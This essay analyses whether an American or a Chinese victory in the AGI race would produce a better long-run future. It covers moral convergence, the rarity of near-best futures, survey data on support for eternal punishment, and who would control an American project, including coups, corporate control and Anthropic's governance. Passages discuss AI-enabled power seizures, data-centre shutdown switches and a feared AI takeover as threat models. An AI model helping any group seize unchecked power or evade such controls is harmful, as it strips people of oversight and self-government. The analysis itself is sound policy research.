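This reasoning is also somewhat circular. Delaney sees it as a point in the West's favour that utilitarianism, effective altruism and concern for the long-run future are more common there, but Delaney holds these views too. People who judge countries by how many residents share their views will tend to prefer places like the one where they formed those views. The argument from pluralism is stronger because it would still apply if Delaney's moral views were wrong.

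Delaney is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better, but quite uncertain about how much better. On that view, b is probably less than 1, but it could be 0.9 or 0.1. For b to be very low, the American side must have a reasonable chance of reaching an excellent future, and such futures may be rare under any government.

### Culture or government

Delaney compares Taiwan with the mainland and blames China's system of government rather than its culture. Korea is a starker case. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about how dogmatic and violent movements could shape the far future, treats the division of Korea as almost a natural experiment. South Koreans are more than twenty times richer than North Koreans and vastly freer, while nearly half of the North's population is malnourished.

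Comparing two pairs of countries can't separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth, trade or American protection. Taiwan was also under martial law until 1987, so an authoritarian government can give way to a democratic one within a generation. That gives reason for hope about China, as long as the change comes before AI makes it impossible.

The essay also sorts deaths from mass violence since 1800 by type of regime. Totalitarian regimes account for 60 percent, other authoritarian regimes for 30 percent and democracies for less than 3 percent. The figures aren't adjusted for how many people lived under each type, and the authors admit that they aren't historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. The authors leave out accidental famines and epidemics because advanced technology should prevent most unintended deaths. Outcomes would then depend more on what powerful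 people want, and deliberate killings are better evidence of that than accidental deaths are.

This is a strong reason to fear totalitarian rule but a weaker reason to assume the worst of China's current leaders. The essay suggests that today's largest authoritarian countries are more pragmatic than the fanatical movements of the past, and that their territorial ambitions might be satisfied.

### Who would build a hell

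A commenter on Delaney's post argued that the West has its own dangerous ideas, including the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. In reply, one of the researchers behind *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reported that more Chinese than American respondents endorsed such punishment.

The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 for the analysis. They required people to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. They also removed people whose answers contradicted each other, such as anyone who said that 80 percent of humanity deserved an extremely happy life and 40 percent deserved unbearable pain for ever.

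Respondents said whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. They also said whether the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever, and whether they would create one. Respondents counted as consistent supporters if they agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" from eleven possible lengths of punishment for the most evil people, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever. Depending on the statement, 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 percent of Americans were consistent supporters.

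A reader then found a table in which a quarter of the Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal agony, and suspected that many had answered at random. The table covered all 2,980 people, including those who had failed the checks. Among the Chinese respondents who passed, the top quarter answered 10 percent or more. The reader replied that such a large drop suggested the Chinese participants had been less careful overall, so even their filtered answers might be noisier. A researcher responded that the combined standard was hard to meet by accident, and that the main results held without filtering.

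The researcher's argument is stronger. Someone answering at random has a three in seven chance of agreeing with a statement on the seven-point scale and a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever". They would therefore count as a consistent supporter only about 4 percent of the time, so random answers would make the Chinese figure too low. People who always chose the last option would raise it, but they would also say that everyone deserved both bliss and agony, and the researchers would have removed them.

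Recruitment is a bigger problem. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that the American and British respondents came from one online service, Prolific, and the rest from another, Positly. Part of the gap between countries may therefore come from differences between the services' users. Among the Americans from Prolific, 39 percent said they were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent in a separate American sample from Positly, which is much closer to representative surveys. Support for creating hell was higher among people with strong religious commitment, so the Prolific sample may understate American support. The samples are also small. If the 1,084 respondents were split equally between countries, there would be about 180 from each, and a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

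The survey didn't include members of the Politburo, and rulers aren't a random sample of the public. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). A political system that promotes sadists or fanatics is therefore more dangerous than a slightly more punitive public, and the survey can't show which country is more likely to promote them.

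Even taken at face value, the gap between the two publics has little effect on b. Suppose that each country picked its ruler at random, that 17 percent of Chinese people and 12 percent of Americans held this view, and that one in a hundred of those people would act on it if they controlled a superintelligence. If the result were worth −10, the expected loss would be 0.017 in China and 0.012 in America. Most of that loss is common to both countries, and the difference changes b by about half a percentage point.

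### Giving an autocracy part of space

Some people hope that the United States and China will reach an agreement instead of racing. Under one such "Plan A", the two countries would develop AGI together, after which China could do whatever it liked with a fixed share of the universe, perhaps proportional to its population. One worry raised on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 was that this might give an autocracy power forever. If the agreement held, a dictator might have unlimited power over as many as 10⁵² people, including digital ones.

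China's share would depend heavily on who else was included. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, but about 80 percent of the combined population of China and the United States.

Most of China's part could go to waste even if the dictator weren't cruel. Getting close to the full value from a galaxy probably requires somebody to try. A ruler who mainly wanted monuments and a loyal population might leave nearly all of it unused, or fill it with things of no value to anyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that a fanatic might consider almost every possible use of matter immoral, including uses that would let vast numbers of people flourish. An indifferent ruler would probably cause much less suffering than one who aimed at it.

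For a linear valuer, though, giving an autocracy a fifth of space is no worse on average than a one in five chance that it gets everything. Suppose a deal gives China 20 percent and the United States the rest, while a race would give the United States a 70 percent chance of taking it all. If China's part is worth nothing, the deal is worth 0.8 and the race 0.7, before counting any risk of disaster. If a Chinese future is as bad as an American one is good, the deal is worth 0.6 and the race 0.4. As long as b is below 1, the deal is better whenever the American share is larger than the American chance of winning.

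The stronger objection is that a deal to divide the universe would make a bad outcome in part of it certain and perhaps permanent. Fanatics with only 1 percent of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering, and if defence is much easier than attack in space, nobody could stop them later. But the universe may end up divided even without a deal. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 percent chance that several powers would remain after transformative AI. In that case, negotiators could at least ask for a ban on torture and a right to leave, though somebody would have to enforce both across interstellar distances.

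## Whether values would converge, and how rare the best futures are

Two people can agree about everything the Chinese and American governments have done, and still one can put b at 0.95 and the other at 0.3. Usually they disagree about whether societies with plenty of time, wealth and AI advice would come to want much the same things, or about how much has to go right for a future to achieve most of the value it could have.

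### The hope that reflection brings agreement

People have done little careful thinking about ethics compared with what AI may make possible. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Some moral disagreement also comes from mistakes about facts or logic. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and AI advisers could help settle that.

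Wealth might help too. If selfish wants can be fully met before altruistic ones, someone who owned a galaxy and cared even slightly about doing good might use nearly all of it to do good. People who care about future generations also tend to save more, so over time they would own more.

Values already seem to be converging. According to the World Values Survey, as countries industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy, people put less weight on tradition and survival and more on self-expression.

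If these trends continued far enough, it would hardly matter who won the race. Even a dictator would eventually work out what was best and do it, and b would be close to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like it.

### Why agreement might not last

Their first reason is that people today mostly agree about things that are useful whatever one wants. Health and control over one's own life, which ordinary Chinese and Americans both value, are partly useful in this way. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience matters, and someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what one wants can both support curing malaria. But if each had a galaxy, the hedonist might fill theirs with minds in a uniform state of bliss that wanted almost nothing, and the other person might consider that galaxy close to worthless.

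People also copy their neighbours or give in to them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the American government, had a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. This kind of agreement might not survive in a world where groups no longer needed each other's approval.

The spread of liberal values has several possible explanations, and few of them imply that it will continue. If liberal societies did well because their values suited an industrial economy, they may lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. This weakens the inference from Welzel's survey that a China made rich by AI would become more liberal. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that a general tendency towards agreement is poor support for objective moral truth without a proper history of what caused it. Many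 past improvements also came about because mistreated groups demanded them, but chickens can't make demands, and companies could design digital minds that never complained.

People also may not act on the values they would reach through reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would want to spend the money on a stranger, but they will probably buy the present anyway. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. The Forethought essay estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is weak evidence, since billionaires have far less than someone who owned a galaxy would. But some selfish desires may never be satisfied, such as the desire to collect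 galaxies or to have more of them than a rival.

Even people who share moral concerns might not fund them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who care a little about the same moral goods and rather more about their own selfish ones. Unless they can coordinate, each will spend on themselves, even though all would prefer that everyone paid for the moral goods.

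A ruler could also choose AI advisers that already share the ruler's outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that people will increasingly trust AI advisers while a handful of companies decide what those advisers are like. China has rules on socialist values in AI, so advisers might push people in China and America in different directions as they reflect.

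Finally, something might cut reflection short. Early decisions could become permanent, competition could favour whichever groups spread fastest, regardless of anyone's ethical views, or a false idea could be so catchy that people who adopted it never gave it up.

The commenter OscarD is more hopeful in a discussion of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay. OscarD argues that most people don't have to care about moral truth, because if a few people look for it, others may gradually adopt their views. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread better than good ones. OscarD answered that if truth and catchiness are unrelated, the few people looking for truth still push views somewhat in the right direction. That seems correct, but it might take a very long time and require a government that lets those people talk.

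### With and without moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is true, people who reason well might come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. But the moral truth might be very strange, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would act on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing something is right always gives a person some motive to do it. Internalists think it does. If so, people might prefer not to find out what is right, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can believe something is right and feel no pull towards it, in which case a whole society could learn what is right and ignore it.

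If there are no such facts, "the right values" might mean whatever a person would want after ideal reflection. Motivation is then less of a problem, but there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same values. Suppose two people became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has ever had, and on what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The two utilitarians would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much to value consistency and how far to depart from their original views.

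*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, notes that Michael Smith has some confidence that fully rational people would come to have the same desires, while David Lewis leaves the question open and David Sobel thinks it unlikely. The draft also describes how realism could solve the problem of motivation. Perhaps anyone who has certain experiences can see that they are good, so people who try enough experiences will want more of the best ones. But even then, a society that wasn't very curious could miss a state a hundred times better than anything it had tried.

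An intermediate view is that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. This view would suit anyone who expects American and Chinese futures to be alike but dreads an AI takeover. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than either broad convergence or almost no convergence, because human nature is too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target. If something outside human nature did, such as the strength of the arguments, it would probably lead other reasoning minds there too.

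### Equal value without agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people would find the correct view and act on it. A high b requires much less, since b would be 1 even if both sides converged on the same mistake.

*Should we expect moral convergence?* separates several things that could happen to the values of civilisations that avoid early disasters:

- They all arrive at roughly the right values, so b is close to 1.
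- They all end up pursuing something like economic or technological power, so b is again close to 1, although both futures may be poor.
- Their final values are effectively random, like the two lottery tickets with the same odds, so b is still close to 1.
- Their final values depend, in a predictable way, on where they started. Here b could be almost anything.

A chaotic process, in which small differences at the start have huge effects that nobody can foresee, counts as random for this purpose.

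The same distinction applies to the best-known image in the Forethought essay. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles they may end up very far apart. If they walk in straight lines, you can predict from their starting directions who will finish nearer to a given place, but if they wander at random, their first few steps tell you very little. OscarD worked out that the expected distance between two random walkers grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would put them ten times as far apart. Any head start one of them had would stay the same size, so it would matter less as that distance grew.

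*Science-informed normativity (2022)* raises the possibility that values are very sensitive to how people rebuild their moral concepts, so that similar starting points lead to very different places. That would be a good reason to doubt convergence, but wanting America to win would also require believing that American starting points lead predictably to somewhere better.

History could provide some evidence of convergence where societies reached similar values separately, rather than through trade or conquest, since this suggests that reflection leads to similar places. The Mohists' early arrival at something like utilitarianism is a small point in favour. Researchers could also give people in several countries the same AI advisers and see whether their opinions moved closer together on unfamiliar questions, such as the treatment of digital minds. They could then change who trained the advisers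 and see how much the answers moved. These experiments would be much shorter than the process they are meant to predict, but they would still be better than guessing.

### How much has to go right

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the available value. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means that things go better than in 99.99 percent of cases. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. A near-best future, in the sense used here, is one worth more than 0.5. (The essay calls these futures "mostly-great" and reserves "near-best" for those above 0.9.)

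A society where everyone is rich and content could still fall short of the best future in many ways. It might choose a small population of very happy people when a much larger one would have been better, or the reverse. It might treat digital minds as property. If it instead gave them the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. It might ban the best experiences, as most countries ban recreational drugs, or give galaxies to people with no good use for them. Most of these choices have no safe option that is acceptable on nearly every moral view.

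A simple model shows how such mistakes compound. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them is worth about 0.48. A single low factor can make the product low even when the others are high. For example, if six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.02.

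The model can be extended to two rivals. If an American future averages 0.5 on each of five independent factors and a Chinese future averages 0.45, b is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. With ten factors, b is about 0.35, so small disadvantages can multiply into a large one. But if the two sides differ on only one factor, b is 0.9 however many factors there are, because the others cancel out.

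It also matters whether the factors move together, as Moorhouse observed in a later discussion. If a society scored equally well or badly on all five, the average product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, although each factor would still average 0.5. A country where one thing, such as openness to argument, affected every major decision could therefore do more than five times as well, on average, as a country whose factors had the same averages but varied independently. It isn't obvious which form of government this favours, since a dictator's good or bad judgement would also affect every decision.

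Especially few futures come close to the best on linear views, which hold that each parcel of resources adds its own value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that settled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A near-best future would also have to use each galaxy well. Because value adds up parcel by parcel, the best future would consist almost entirely of whichever arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit. If this arrangement is far better than nearly all the others, a universe full of ordinarily happy people would miss most of the possible value.

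There is little direct evidence that the best uses of the future are so much better than others. The essay cites a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It also quotes Dostoevsky, who wrote of his epilepsy that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of such bliss. The authors doubt that he would have made the trade. They reasonably add that human brains are all much alike, so other kinds of mind might feel far more, but nobody knows how much more.

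A near-best future could be likely even if very few possible futures are that good. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, the chance of a near-best future depends on whether anyone will aim for it, and so partly on whether values would converge.

### A ratio of chances

Let q_O and q_R be the chances that one's own side and the rival would reach a near-best future if they won. Count such a future as worth 1, and let every other future be worth m. Then

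b = (q_R + (1 − q_R)m) / (q_O + (1 − q_O)m)

If m is tiny, b is roughly q_R divided by q_O. Suppose one's own side has a 4 percent chance. The table shows b for rivals with a 2 percent and a 3.8 percent chance, and the break-even risk for each in the earlier example, where racing raised the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent.

| Value of an ordinary future (m) | b, rival's chance 2% | Break-even risk | b, rival's chance 3.8% | Break-even risk |
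|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 points | 0.95 | 1.4 points |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 12 points | 0.96 | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 3.7 points | 0.99 | 0.4 points |
| 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.1 points | 0.9995 | 0.01 points |

In the top row, at least 96 percent of the futures that could follow either side's victory are equally mediocre, but one side's victory could still be worth twice as much as the other's.

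Someone who estimates 4 and 3.8 percent probably thinks the two sides face similar obstacles. On this view, neither government is looking for the best use of a galaxy, and success would depend on luck or on a period of reflection that either might allow. Someone who estimates 4 and 2 percent thinks success depends on something America has more of, such as the freedom to defend unpopular ideas.

Rarity doesn't determine which of them is right. If near-best futures were a hundred times rarer, with chances of 0.04 and 0.02 percent, b would still be about a half, as long as ordinary futures were worth next to nothing. For any given pair of unequal chances, a lower m moves b further from 1, because the two sides no longer share a large amount of ordinary value. But a lower m also weakens the usual complaints about China, because if ordinary futures are worth almost nothing by comparison, censorship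 and inequality matter mainly as clues to which side would find and pursue the best futures.

MacAskill's overall estimate doesn't determine b either. He once put the future's expected value, if we survive, at less than 1 percent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent. Suppose it is 7 percent and each side is equally likely to win. The two futures could be worth 9.3 and 4.7 percent, which makes b about a half, or 7.2 and 6.8 percent, which makes it about 0.95.

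A direct comparison of the two sides would be more useful. It could cover how each side treats people who argue for strange moral views, whether those people ever change policy, and whether officials plan to leave open major decisions about space and digital minds. General research on how good conscious experience can get would help estimate m, but it wouldn't show which side is more likely to reach the best experiences.

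Calling a future ordinary or mediocre can also mislead. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best need not be barren and could still be wildly better than the world today. A reader in the same thread accepts that the target is narrow but asks why anyone should aim for a future they will probably never reach when they could make improvements that reliably lead to a better one. This is a fair criticism of aiming for perfection, and it fits the bottom rows of the table better than the top one. If m is close to zero, a merely better future adds little value by the standards of a linear valuer.

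### When a pleasant future is nearly enough

All of this changes if value has a low ceiling. Suppose that a common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, is worth 0.8. Any government that gave people safe, free and pleasant lives would then achieve most of the value, and settling more galaxies would add little. The sceptics would therefore be right to argue about how a typical person would live. If the Chinese version were worth 0.7, b would be about 0.88, even if China never made another moral discovery.

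Moorhouse and MacAskill think few plausible views are so easygoing. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe isn't enough, because someone who believes in one may still act much like a linear valuer. The ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

One option is to apply a limit to the good and the bad separately and then add the results. Suppose one star system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the upper limit, and one star system of misery gets equally far towards the lower one. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars that used one of them for misery would lose half of what it had gained. On this view, Delaney can't dismiss persecution as a tiny part of a very large total, and b depends on which side would come closer to eliminating suffering.

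The other option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. A future with ordinary flaws really can be near-best on this view, but the view has a strange result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the happiness elsewhere, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it near-best.

OscarD proposed a way round this in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse (username finm). Under this proposal, the value of the world would be average welfare multiplied by a function of population that gradually levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump and said Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good, because a small chance of an enormous, miserable future would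 outweigh the limited benefits of a happy one.

These are serious objections, but on linear views it would be right to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10 percent chance of the best future. MacAskill and finm admit that their own intuitions are strongly against this, and conclude that the intuitions are mistaken. Someone who trusts those intuitions more than they do has a reason to take low ceilings seriously, and so to expect a higher b.

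### Averaging over the possibilities

Most people should be unsure which of these views is right, but it isn't obvious how to average them. Suppose an ordinary future is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the other, and the chances of a near-best future are 4 and 2 percent, as before. If both views get equal weight and the best future is worth 1 on each, b is about 0.97. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is instead a hundred times larger on the linear view, b is about 0.58.

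MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it is a mistake to give the best future the same value on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have reduced the linear view's weight in decisions about projects of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the fairer methods give linear views more influence over choices among good futures, but they don't claim to have found the right method.

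Uncertainty about convergence is easier to handle, because the moral scale can stay fixed. Suppose there is an even chance that both societies would converge on good values. If they would, an American future is worth 0.5 and a Chinese one 0.45. If they would not, the futures are worth 0.001 and 0.0005. So b is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but about 0.9 overall, because almost all the expected value comes from the first case.

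Carl Shulman made a related criticism of the product model in reply to MacAskill and finm. If a great many factors have to go right, making the future ten times better may only raise its value from a ten-billionth of the best future's to a billionth. Far more is at stake if societies would normally get things right, and the priority is then to stop something from derailing them, such as a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship". MacAskill replied that the effect of fixing one factor depends on how many there are, since fixing one out of five could make a big difference even if fixing one out of a hundred would not.

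If Shulman is right, b depends less on American and Chinese ideas of a good life than on which country's victory is more likely to end in that kind of dictatorship. China is already a dictatorship, but an American victory could produce one too.

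## Who would control the future if one's own side won

An American victory could leave control with elected institutions, a president and a few officials, the leaders of a company, or a coalition of allied states, though people who want America to win often picture a future shaped by American voters. These groups might use the future very differently, so V_O has to be an average over them, weighted by how likely each is to end up in charge.

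### How the first project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first group to build AGI might end up governing the world, even if nobody intended it. The builders would have to decide whose instructions the AGI should follow. They might write a constitution for it, but someone would still have to settle unclear cases and approve changes, and by default that would be the project's governing board.

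If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, block rival projects and claim the resources of space. The board would then decide what happened to the world. It could hand power back, for example by giving the AI to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to.

This is only one scenario, and it requires progress that is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in a single project. If progress is slower, or the project depends on outside suppliers, other people have time to respond.

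Whether the project could become a world government also depends on who runs it. A company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project is harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they got access to the AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop.

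Forethought nevertheless favours a coalition, because its members could restrain one another. The recommendations are tentative, and apply only to the extent that one takes the world-government scenario seriously. They amount to a project with four features:

- Governments lead it. Nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or simply ignore it.
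- Several countries share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can resist.
- The countries are democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries likeliest to join.
- The arrangement is temporary, because people could design a better one later with the help of advanced AI.

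Another argument for stopping at democracies, rather than representing everyone, is that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

For a linear valuer, dividing control of the future among more people doesn't by itself raise the expected value. Suppose one person in a thousand would use resources superbly and everyone else would waste them. A dictator chosen at random would have a 0.1 percent chance of using everything superbly. If a hundred million people each controlled an equal share, about 0.1 percent of the total would be used superbly, which has the same expected value. Broad representation is better only if people persuade one another and make good bargains, or if dictators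 tend to be worse than randomly chosen people. Both seem likely, since people who seize power are seldom the most scrupulous, but neither follows from the number of people represented.

### What a coalition could prevent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a possible coalition founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

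The idea is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is safer than any one. If each of the nine leaders had an independent 20 percent chance of being a would-be dictator, there would be about a 0.3 percent chance that at least six of them were. But their ambitions would not be independent, since a political movement can spread across several democracies at once. Even so, would-be dictators might struggle to agree on which of them should rule.

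The bigger danger is that the United States might stop following the rules once it had AGI. To guard against this, the proposal would split the encrypted model among the founders and give each country's leaders access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, though, so the switches would have to work even if American soldiers were guarding the buildings.

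The temporary arrangement has a similar weakness. The draft treaty calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Whoever held power in the meantime would have a strong position in the negotiations and might prefer not to finish them.

### A small ruling class

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates several claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. Even if AI could give a superpower complete dominance, it might not be good for America to have it. Even if it were good, America might not be able to get it soon enough to justify the effort. And a race might still be a bad bet once other countries respond.

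American dominance could give power to a small "ruling class" made up of the government and the people who built the AI, which is one reason to doubt that it would be good. Such power might corrupt this class and erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Anyone who thinks AI could defeat China has to take the risk of a coup seriously, because the same systems could be used at home. Mateusz doubts that the United States could get a decisive lead, and points out that it failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being much stronger than its opponents. That argument is less reassuring about a coup than about world conquest, because an American president would need much less of an advantage to overpower American citizens than to overpower China, which has nuclear weapons and AI of its own.

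Amodei also argues that if several countries had powerful AI, they might hold one another in check, but each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the CCP among the actors he worries might misuse it to seize power. The need for human enforcers limits autocrats and also protects democracies, but it would disappear if a handful of officials could run an army of drones.

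Existing law may not stop a government from using AI to control its own citizens. For example, Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record everything people say in public places. Until now, officials could not have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was disloyal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior officers.

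Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely a seizure of power is. One published guess gives a 35 percent chance that the Americans in charge of advanced AI would start ignoring the public and keep power for themselves. The guess isn't based on data, but someone estimating V_O could safely leave out this risk only if the guess were far too high.

### What a company might do with the future

Companies build the leading American systems, so a company's leaders might be the first people able to take control. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered around a few companies, "almost by accident".

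Amodei's public proposals mostly involve giving away power and money. He wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. He suggests a basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work. He also thinks society as a whole should work out what people should strive for and what makes a good life, but he proposes little else about the long-run future.

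It would be good if a company with this much power behaved that way. But people make such promises before they have the power, and the promises leave open who would decide what to do with 10²² star systems. A chief executive might sincerely plan to consult everyone and then find that the public wanted something the executive thought was terrible.

A company that pursued only profit would make whatever its customers would pay for. Those customers now include billions of wage earners. If human labour lost its value, most spending power would belong to people who owned capital or received money from a government. The future would then reflect the values of shareholders and whichever governments could still tax them.

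The profit motive could be especially harmful to digital minds. A company that sold their labour would lose a great deal if the law began to treat them as workers with rights. Because there could be so many digital minds, the company's interest in denying them rights could matter more than all its dealings with humans.

Competition would make it harder to act on better motives. If one company declined to sell something harmful, another could sell it instead. A company with no serious competitors would be freer to do good, but also freer to do whatever its leaders liked.

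A company would arguably be more inclusive than a national project. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so even a perfectly democratic American project would leave out everyone else, whereas foreigners can buy shares in a company. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, sharing control equally among Americans alone scores about 0.96, while global share ownership is probably nearer 0.9. Both are very unequal, and owning shares helps only if shareholders have a say in what the company does.

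### Anthropic as an example

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows how little say ordinary people may have. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public will be able to buy ordinary shares with one vote each, but those shares together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. A single special share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1 percent on almost everything shareholders decide.

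The seven founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If they all did, they would together own about 2 percent of the company and still control the majority of votes. The special share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The founders can't choose most of the board, however. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has that power. It is a separate body with five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. Its members include the head of a global health organisation, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Together, the seven founders and four trustees could elect every director.

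The trust could replace a majority of the directors, who could then overrule the chief executive. This check is real but indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If AI progress became very fast, a bad decision might cause harm before the trustees had appointed new directors.

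It is also unclear who could overrule the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors and that the agreement governing them isn't public. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the public filing, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. That power would protect shareholders from bad trustees, but it would also let investors remove a check on the pursuit of profit.

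Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people and the company's stated purpose of benefiting humanity in the long run. This lets them sacrifice profit but gives them little guidance on which sacrifices to make. For example, a director who wanted to fill galaxies with happy digital minds and one who wanted to leave them empty could both claim to be serving humanity.

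Anthropic designed this structure partly to resist pressure from investors, and it may well do that. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. But protection from outsiders is only valuable if the insiders are good, and almost everyone affected by their decisions is an outsider. Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for AI companies, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent things like fraud.

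### What limits a company

One objection is that no company could get away with taking over the world, because it has no army, police force or right to rule. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth on his list of threats, below autocracies with large data centres, because many of the steps towards an AI dictatorship would be illegal for a company or at least look very suspicious. Customers could also leave, and competitors might have AI nearly as good.

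These limits are strong today, but they would be weaker if somebody won the race. Competitors can't do much to restrain a company that is far ahead of them. The law works only if officials notice a crime and can enforce a judgment. Amodei also warns that a company could use its products to brainwash its enormous number of users, which wouldn't require an army and might not be obvious.

The government would probably step in before a company became that powerful. That is a good reason to think corporate rule is unlikely, but a much weaker reason to think ordinary Americans would be in control, because that would depend on who in the government took charge. If Congress and the courts kept control, the intervention would make a democratic future more likely, but if the president put the project under a few loyal officials, it would replace one small group with another.

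### Averaging over the possible winners

Suppose an American victory has a 60 percent chance of leaving democratic institutions in control, a 30 percent chance of putting a small group in charge and a 10 percent chance of leaving control with a company. Let these futures be worth 1, 0.5 and 0.7. (A coalition of democracies could count as democratic control or have its own entry.) Then

V_O = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.82

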